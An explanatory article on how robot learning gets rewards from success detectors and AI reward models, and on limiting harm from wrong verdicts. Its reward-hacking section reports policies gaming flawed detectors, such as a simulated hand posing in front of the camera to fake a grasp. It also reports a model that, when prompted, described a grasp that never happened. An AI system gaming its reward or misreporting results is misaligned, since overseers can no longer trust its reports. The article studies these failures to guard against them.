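In reinforcement learning, a robot practises a task and receives a number, the reward, for what it does. Training then makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. HIL-SERL, a system that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, developed for physical robots, gets its reward from a yes-or-no success detector:

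1. An operator steers the robot through the task and collects about 200 images of the finished task and 1,000 of unfinished states. This takes around five minutes.
2. A program trains a classifier on these images, usually to an accuracy above 95%. The operator may add examples to correct its mistakes.
3. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
4. The robot practises. The classifier judges the current camera images, and the reward is 1 if it reports that the task is complete and 0 otherwise.
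5. A network called the critic learns to predict how much reward will follow from each action.
6. Training shifts the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. If the robot gets stuck, the operator takes over briefly, and the corrections join the training data.

The critic is needed because most actions earn no reward themselves. Let *s* be the current state, *a* the action, *r* its reward, and *s*′ and *a*′ the next state and action. Training moves the critic's estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards

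*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ = 0.97, for example, the action that completes the task is worth 1, the action before it 0.97, and an action 50 steps earlier 0.22.

If the classifier wrongly accepts a memory card that is only resting on its slot, every action that led there gains value in the same way. Because the classifier judges many images per attempt, even a low error rate can produce false rewards in many attempts. If it wrongly accepted 1% of images, and its errors were independent, 63% of failed attempts lasting 100 images would receive at least one false reward.

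HIL-SERL's policies nevertheless succeeded in every evaluation trial on tasks such as inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf, while policies trained by imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. But the conditions were favourable, because each task had its own classifier and a person usually supervised the practice.

### RECAP: scoring each step of a long attempt

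*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that applies reinforcement learning to a large VLA and to longer jobs, including making espresso and folding laundry. RECAP starts from a single label per attempt, success or failure. People supply the labels, but a detector could do so instead.

The reward is −1 for every step before the last. The last step's reward is 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty, −*C*, if it failed. In a successful attempt, the remaining rewards therefore add up to minus the number of steps left. A network called the value function, *V*, learns to use the camera images and the instruction to predict the sum of the remaining rewards.

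The program then calculates whether a stretch of *N* steps went better than expected. This quantity is called the advantage:

*A* = (rewards during the *N* steps) + *V*(after) − *V*(before).

Suppose the value function predicts −200 when the robot starts to fold a sleeve. Fifty steps later, it predicts −120. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = +30, so the robot saved the equivalent of 30 steps. If the shirt had slipped and the later prediction were −260, the advantage would be −110.

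A program compares each advantage with a threshold for the task and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the VLA's input. Human corrections always count as positive. The VLA trains on all the attempts, including failures, which may contain many good movements before the mistake. It learns which movements go with which label, and at run time it receives the positive label.

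On varied laundry and espresso tasks, training on the robot's own attempts and human corrections more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues list the dependence on human labels as a limitation. If a detector replaced people, false successes would harm training, because one wrong label removes the failure penalty from the calculation for every step of the attempt.

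### RoboReward

A developer could avoid training a detector for each task by using a general VLM to supply rewards. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 VLMs in this role, including two the researchers had trained. Each model received a video and an instruction, and graded the final state from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). The researchers chose grades because simulated robots learned faster from a model's progress scores than from its yes-or-no verdicts.

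The data came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of demonstrations from many laboratories, and RoboArena, a set of policy tests that people had scored. The demonstrations were all successes, so the researchers created lower-scoring examples by rewriting instructions or cutting videos short. A VLM filtered out examples with doubtful grades, leaving 45,072 for training. A person also checked every test example, and 2,831 remained.

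Without the new examples, the average error of the smaller RoboReward model, which has 4 billion parameters, rose from 0.85 to 1.45 grades.

The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of all, at 0.67 grades. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.69, and GPT-5 scored 0.81. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.91. The newest model in the test dates from December 2025, so current models may do better.

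The researchers then used some of these grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gaps between RoboReward and the person could be partly due to chance. The difference between the two models on the monkey task is harder to attribute to chance.

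A person would easily have caught some of Gemini's errors. In one attempt, the gripper missed the drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but the model gave it 5 out of 5. When prompted to describe that attempt, the model generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. It gave only 2 to another attempt in which the robot had opened the drawer. It also gave full marks when the monkey was apparently still hanging above the towel.

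RoboReward's lead also may not hold on other data. In *FailBench*, which used yes-or-no verdicts instead of grades, RoboReward did worse than the general model it was built on.

### Why training finds the detector's mistakes

A detector can pass an ordinary accuracy test and still fail as a reward. Suppose a detector accepts 90% of attempts in which the gripper stops beside the drawer's handle with the drawer shut, and makes no other mistakes. At first, the robot does this in only 1% of its attempts. In the other 99%, it pulls the handle, which opens the drawer 40% of the time. The detector's accuracy on these early attempts is 99.1%.

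However, stopping beside the handle earns an average reward of 0.9, while pulling it earns 0.4, so training favours stopping. If the robot eventually does nothing else, the drawer never opens, but the detector marks 90% of attempts as successes and its accuracy falls to 10%. Researchers call this reward hacking. It requires no intention to deceive, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

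In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips of a simulated robot, and a model learned to predict their preferences. The robot trained on the model's predictions. In a grasping task, the simulated hand learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it looked as if it had grasped the object, though a view from the side would have shown that it had not.

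Detectors based on VLMs have the same weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy to assemble a nut using only rewards from an untuned VLM. The rewards rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that reward hacking was also the main cause of failure when general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards. With the paper's own reward model, failures more often came from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Those failures are easier to notice because the reported success stays low.

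A more accurate detector still helps. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts and the success of the policy trained on it. But a detector that is accurate on average may still make errors in a pattern that a policy can learn to repeat.

Training a robot against a detector changes the robot's attempts, so any limit on false alarms set by conformal prediction may no longer hold, as Wan and colleagues note.

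### Checking the gain with other detectors

Confirmed improvement, one of the nine measures that Wan and colleagues propose, compares the training detector with a panel of detectors that played no part in training. The share of the gain that the panel confirms is

(gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training detector).

Suppose the developer in the drawer example stops training partway. The robot now pulls the handle in 60% of attempts and opens the drawer in 80% of those. In the other 40% of attempts, it stops beside the handle. The training detector still accepts 90% of these failures, while a panel that uses a side camera accepts only 10%.

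| Measure | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success according to the training detector | About 40% | 84% | 44 points |
| Success according to the panel | About 40% | 52% | 12 points |
| Drawer actually open | About 40% | 48% | 8 points |

The panel confirms 12/44, or 27%, of the reported gain. The developer can also have the panel judge only the attempts that the training detector accepted. Here the panel would reject about 39% of them, compared with about 2% before training. Repeating this check throughout training would show when the detector's verdicts began to diverge from the panel's.

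A low ratio doesn't always mean that the policy has exploited the detector. If error rates stay constant, a detector with balanced accuracy *b* reports only 2*b* − 1 times the true gain. A training detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 would report 90% of the true gain, and a panel with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the best score in *FailBench*, would report 54%. The ratio would then be 0.6 even if the whole improvement were real. The ratio is also unstable when the training detector reports only a small gain, so Wan and colleagues recommend publishing both gains alongside the ratio.

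A high ratio can also be misleading. If every detector on the panel used the same camera and made the same mistake about the handle, the panel would show a gain that didn't exist. The panel should include detectors with different views or sensors, and a person should label a sample of attempts from before and after training.

Researchers have measured how far they can optimise a language model against a reward model before its true performance starts to fall. As of September 2026, Wan and colleagues had found no shared robotics benchmark for comparing how easily policies can exploit different detectors. They found only tests that developers had run on their own reward models. *CriticHack* (2026), which appeared in October, studies this exploitation by evaluating visual rewards while robot policies train against them.

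## How wrong verdicts cause harm and how to limit it

A wrong verdict causes harm through what the robot or a person does next, so the same mistake can be trivial in one task and dangerous in another. If a robot wrongly reports that a pen is in its holder, someone finds the pen on the desk, but a wrong report that a burner is off may lead someone to leave the house with it on.

### Three routes to harm

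After a false success, the robot continues as if the failed step had worked. A robot that wrongly judges a bottle cap to be tight may pack the bottle on its side, and the leak appears several steps after the mistake. Perseverance went on to seal a tube that contained no rock. After a false completion, a person may be the one who acts on the mistake. Someone who is told that the stove is off has little reason to check it, when they might otherwise have done so.

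After a false failure, the robot repeats an action it has already finished. Whether this does harm depends partly on the command. Repeating "Turn the knob to off" leaves the burner off, but repeating "Press the power button" turns it back on.

Doses add up in the same way. Suppose a laboratory robot adds one dose to each of 200 vials a day and never misses, but its detector rejects 5% of successes. If the robot repeats the dose after each rejection, about ten vials a day get at least a double dose. Weighing the vial before repeating would help, because the robot could then add only what is missing. Improving the policy wouldn't, because the robot already never misses. Screws need a similar limit, which was missing in the experiment that ruined a plastic thread.

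A stop can also do harm if it comes at the wrong moment. If a monitor raises a false alarm while the arm is lifting a pot of boiling water, the arm has to keep holding the pot, and the burner the robot turned on keeps heating. Stopping in the middle of the lift can be more dangerous than finishing it.

### Mars Polar Lander

A false signal of completion probably destroyed NASA's Mars Polar Lander on December 3, 1999. The lander was supposed to descend first on a parachute and then on rocket engines, which had to shut down as soon as it touched the ground. The likely course of events was as follows:

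1. The lander unfolded its three legs while it was still hanging from the parachute. Each leg had a magnetic sensor for detecting contact with the ground.
2. The movement of the legs produced a brief false signal. Tests on similar hardware produced such signals too, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings.
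3. The software kept the signal in memory, although it was not yet using the sensors to control the engines.
4. About 40 metres above the ground, the software began to act on touchdown signals, found the stored one and shut down the engines.
5. The lander fell and hit the ground at roughly 50 miles (80 km) per hour, as Spaceflight Now reported.

The board that investigated the crash had little doubt about this cause. However, it could not rule out others because the lander sent no data during its descent, according to JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) reports that one more line of code would have fixed the fault.

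The rule requiring two consecutive readings sets a holding time, like the one second for which the mug must stay on its coaster. It failed because that time was shorter than the disturbance it had to filter out. The software also relied on old evidence, as a robot arm's program would if it judged a placement from an image taken before the gripper opened.

Neither testing nor review caught the fault. Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the tests missed the false signal because engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior JPL experts listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure. The contractor's description of the software and its tests left them with no concerns, but the software did not behave as intended. Reviewers of a robot's success detector should therefore ask for a test in which the detector must reject a staged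 false signal, rather than rely on a description of the design.

### Why success and safety need separate tests

Even a perfect success detector would not make a robot safe, because a robot can complete a task in a dangerous way. In tests at Mercedes-Benz factories, a humanoid running Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked and packed car parts successfully in 96% of attempts, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*, a Romanian news report. That figure doesn't show whether the robot hit anything on the way. Wan and colleagues list task success and safety as separate claims that a verdict can express.

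Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, tested how closely the two go together. They wrote ten safety rules in a temporal logic for recordings of finite length. The rules fall into eight categories, including collisions, unstable grasps, objects that don't settle after release, and contact between raw food and clean dishes. One rule reads

□(*grasped* → (*stable grasp* U *released*)),

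where □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then" and U means "until". In words, whenever the robot has grasped an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. A program checks this rule as follows:

1. At every time step, it reads the simulator's exact state and works out which statements are true, such as "the robot has grasped an object".
2. It waits until a grasp begins. This counts as a triggered event, an occasion on which the robot could break the rule.
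3. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the program records a violation and how long it lasts.
4. Once the robot has recovered, the program resets itself and waits for the next grasp, so it can count several violations in one attempt.

The main score is the number of violations divided by the number of triggered events, so that a policy doesn't look safe just because it attempted very little. Suppose one policy grasps 1,000 objects and loses its hold on 60, while another grasps 100 and loses its hold on 10. The second has fewer violations but a higher rate, 0.10 against 0.06.

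The researchers scored seven policies on 40 tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and 50 household tasks from RoboCasa365, with 50 attempts per task. Not every policy ran on both benchmarks. The more successful policies broke fewer safety rules on LIBERO, where the correlation between success and violations was −0.99, but tended to break more on RoboCasa365, where it was +0.66.

The safer conclusion from the RoboCasa365 result is that a policy's success rate didn't reliably predict its safety on the harder benchmark. Huang and colleagues go further and conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe on complex tasks. The result is weak evidence for this because it comes from only five policies. A rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.97, so the true relationship could go in either direction.

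Within each policy, failed attempts had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per triggered event as successful ones, so better task performance removes some danger. But successful attempts also contained violations, and a success detector would correctly accept those attempts. In tasks involving plating and serving food, the violation rate was higher among successes (about 0.10) than among all attempts (about 0.06).

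A policy can also look safer in tests of short tasks than it will be in long ones. On RoboCasa365, the violation rate rose from about 0.03 in the shortest tasks to about 0.075 in the longest. The kind of violation also differed by policy. OpenVLA had the most trouble with collisions, while π₀ and π₀.₅ mostly failed to get objects or liquids fully into their containers.

These rates come from fixed policies in two simulators and may not hold for physical robots. On a physical robot, the program would also need sensors to detect contact, grip and movement, and sensor errors would affect its results.

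A yes-or-no safety rule also leaves out how serious a violation was. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force. A contact of 201 newtons and an impact of 500 newtons both break the limit, though the second is far more likely to hurt someone. The benchmark therefore measures severity. In one experiment, training the policy π₀.₅ on the benchmark's safety labels raised the share of safe attempts from 85.0% to 90.8%, which still left about one in eleven unsafe.

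### Google's safety work on Gemini Robotics ER 2

An orchestrator can cause harm by issuing a dangerous command or by misjudging the result of a harmless one. Google DeepMind released the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2 to test for the first problem, dangerous commands. According to Parada, it measures whether an orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, which are commands passed between the orchestrator and programs such as a VLA. It also measures whether the orchestrator can predict when a task is impossible and whether it asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu add that it covers enforcing safety constraints and monitoring the surroundings.

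These abilities all concern whether to act. A model could have them and still classify a lit burner as off, so a developer has to measure verdict errors separately.

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) cite an earlier Google DeepMind benchmark that tested whether models kept within a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all had violation rates of at least 30%. These models date from 2025, and Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 follows safety instructions significantly better than its predecessor.

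They also report that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work only once the area was clear. The demonstration shows that the model can stop the robot, but not how often it would fail. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar feature in the older Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The company compares its safeguards to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover.

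Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare, transport and any other setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this could cover a robot that uses a stove. The developer of such a robot can't rely on the model's "done" verdict alone to prevent a fire.

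Google has since released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which steers around hazards as it works. The company says this raised safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and by 43% around people, according to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*. Without the starting rates, these increases don't show how often the robot was still unsafe.

### Stops that don't depend on the detector

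A robot should stop for a person even when a learned model's verdict is wrong. Industrial robots therefore have a protective stop, which a safety device triggers automatically. For example, a laser scanner near the floor detects someone's legs and signals a safety controller, which halts the arm whatever the policy is doing. An emergency stop also halts the robot, but a person has to press a button.

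The protective stop needs its own sensors because one fault can affect everything that uses the same cameras. The group Robocurve found that robots exceeded its accepted risk threshold in 27% of tests, and in 88% when researchers blurred the camera images, Știrile ProTV reports. A success detector or person detector using those blurred images would probably have got worse at the same time as the policy.

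The stop also needs a guaranteed response time. Engineers calculate how far from the robot a person must be when the scanner detects them as

*S* = *K* × *T* + *C*,

where *K* is the person's speed, *T* is the longest possible time from detection to standstill and *C* is an extra margin that depends on the sensor. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a *T* of 0.5 seconds, the distance is 0.8 metres plus the margin. If a VLM usually answers in half a second but occasionally takes three, *T* is at least three seconds and the distance at least 4.8 metres. A model that runs over a network may have no guaranteed maximum at all.

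Reliability requirements are just as hard to meet with a learned model. Robot safety functions commonly have to meet performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or more than 340 years on one robot. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple components and a design in which a single fault doesn't disable the stop. No comparable calculation exists for a large neural network.

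How the arm stops determines what happens to anything it is holding. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Effect on a held load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller cuts power to the motors at once, and mechanical brakes stop the arm | The arm may swing off its path, and a gripper that needs power may drop the load |
| 1 | The motors slow the arm under control, then the controller cuts their power | The stop is smoother, but a gripper that needs power may still drop the load |
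| 2 | The motors slow the arm under control, and the power stays on | The arm and gripper keep holding, but a fault could move the arm |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. When the alarm comes from a success detector and nobody is in danger, category 2 is often better because the robot can keep holding a full pot. A safety controller should then check that the arm stays still.

Protective stops limit harm from the robot's own movement, but they don't prevent a double dose or correct a false report that the stove is off. They can switch off a burner only if someone has connected it to the safety controller.

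Developers have also begun to add software safeguards between the orchestrator and the robot. *LEASH* (2026) describes one that works with nearly any general AI model. The planner and the safeguard's three gates share one safety policy. This keeps their decisions consistent, but an omission in the policy could affect all of them, so such a layer can't replace a scanner with its own wiring.

### What the standards and the law cover

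ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 applies to the robot and Part 2 to the workplace where a company installs it. The 2025 edition incorporates guidance that ISO had published separately on people working close to robots, including limits on contact force. It also adds cybersecurity requirements, since an attacker who can change a robot's settings may be able to disable a safeguard.

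The standard covers matters such as collision forces, emergency stops and where the robot may move. Eide and Holt point out that it does not cover whether an AI system can recognise that it should not act. A robot can therefore meet the standard and still misjudge whether its task is done.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. As adopted in 2023, it requires an independent body to assess machine-learning systems before sale if they perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This requirement could cover a detector that decides whether the robot may move near a person, but normally not one that only decides whether to retry placing a pen. It is less clear how the requirement applies to a model that no longer changes after sale.

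The regulation doesn't set a maximum error rate for success detectors. The manufacturer has to assess the risks of the whole machine, which should include the consequences of a wrong verdict.

Eide and Holt, who work for the robotics company Wybe Labs, propose an additional permission for each combination of robot, kind of task and site. Under their illustrative thresholds, a robot working near people in an institution such as a care home would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. A robot with one intervention in 400 hours would meet that limit, but its true rate could still be about 1.4 per 100 hours, the upper end of a 95% interval. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these thresholds empirically.

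### Holding states, confirmations and logs

Developers also have to decide in advance how the robot can pause safely at each step, because standing still isn't always safe. A robot carrying a pot of boiling water, for example, might set the pot on a cold burner, open its gripper and draw back its arm. If it can't do that, it should hold the pot level and call someone.

Eide and Holt propose a fixed order for such cases. The robot secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. It secures the object first so that it doesn't drop a load in order to withdraw. The list does not include shutting down equipment the robot has switched on, so a kitchen robot would need an extra step to turn off the burner. The order also changes when a person is in the robot's path, because the protective stop has to act at once.

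Before an irreversible step, the robot should check its verdict against evidence it has not already used. To confirm that a burner is off, for example, it could check that the temperature falls over the next minute. If a person confirms the verdict, the robot should show them the current image or measurement, because someone who sees only the word "done" may approve the detector's false success. Confirmation doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the check, such as a spill while pouring.

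A log can keep the robot from treating a guess as a fact. Each entry should record whether the robot has verified a condition or only assumed it, and on what evidence. The table shows three entries from an imaginary kitchen robot.

| Condition | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pot is on the back burner | Verified | Overhead image taken after the gripper opened |
| The burner is off | Assumed | The arm turned the knob, but there is no temperature reading |
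| The lid is on the pot | Assumed | The last image of the lid is from before the arm moved the pot |

The program listed the lid as "verified" until the arm moved the pot, then downgraded the entry because the movement could have knocked the lid off. Mars Polar Lander's software had no such rule for its stored touchdown signal.

The orchestrator can use the status to limit what the robot does next. While the burner is only assumed to be off, it might let the robot wipe the counter but not put a plastic bowl on the burner. The robot should make the same distinction when it reports to a person, for example by saying "I turned the knob, but I haven't checked that the burner is off," so that the person knows what to check.

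A log helps investigators find out afterwards which verdict was wrong and what the robot did because of it. JPL's board had no data from the lander's descent, and its main recommendation for the next Mars lander was to transmit data during the descent. A log can't correct a wrong verdict, though, and an entry marked "verified" is only as reliable as the sensor and detector behind it.
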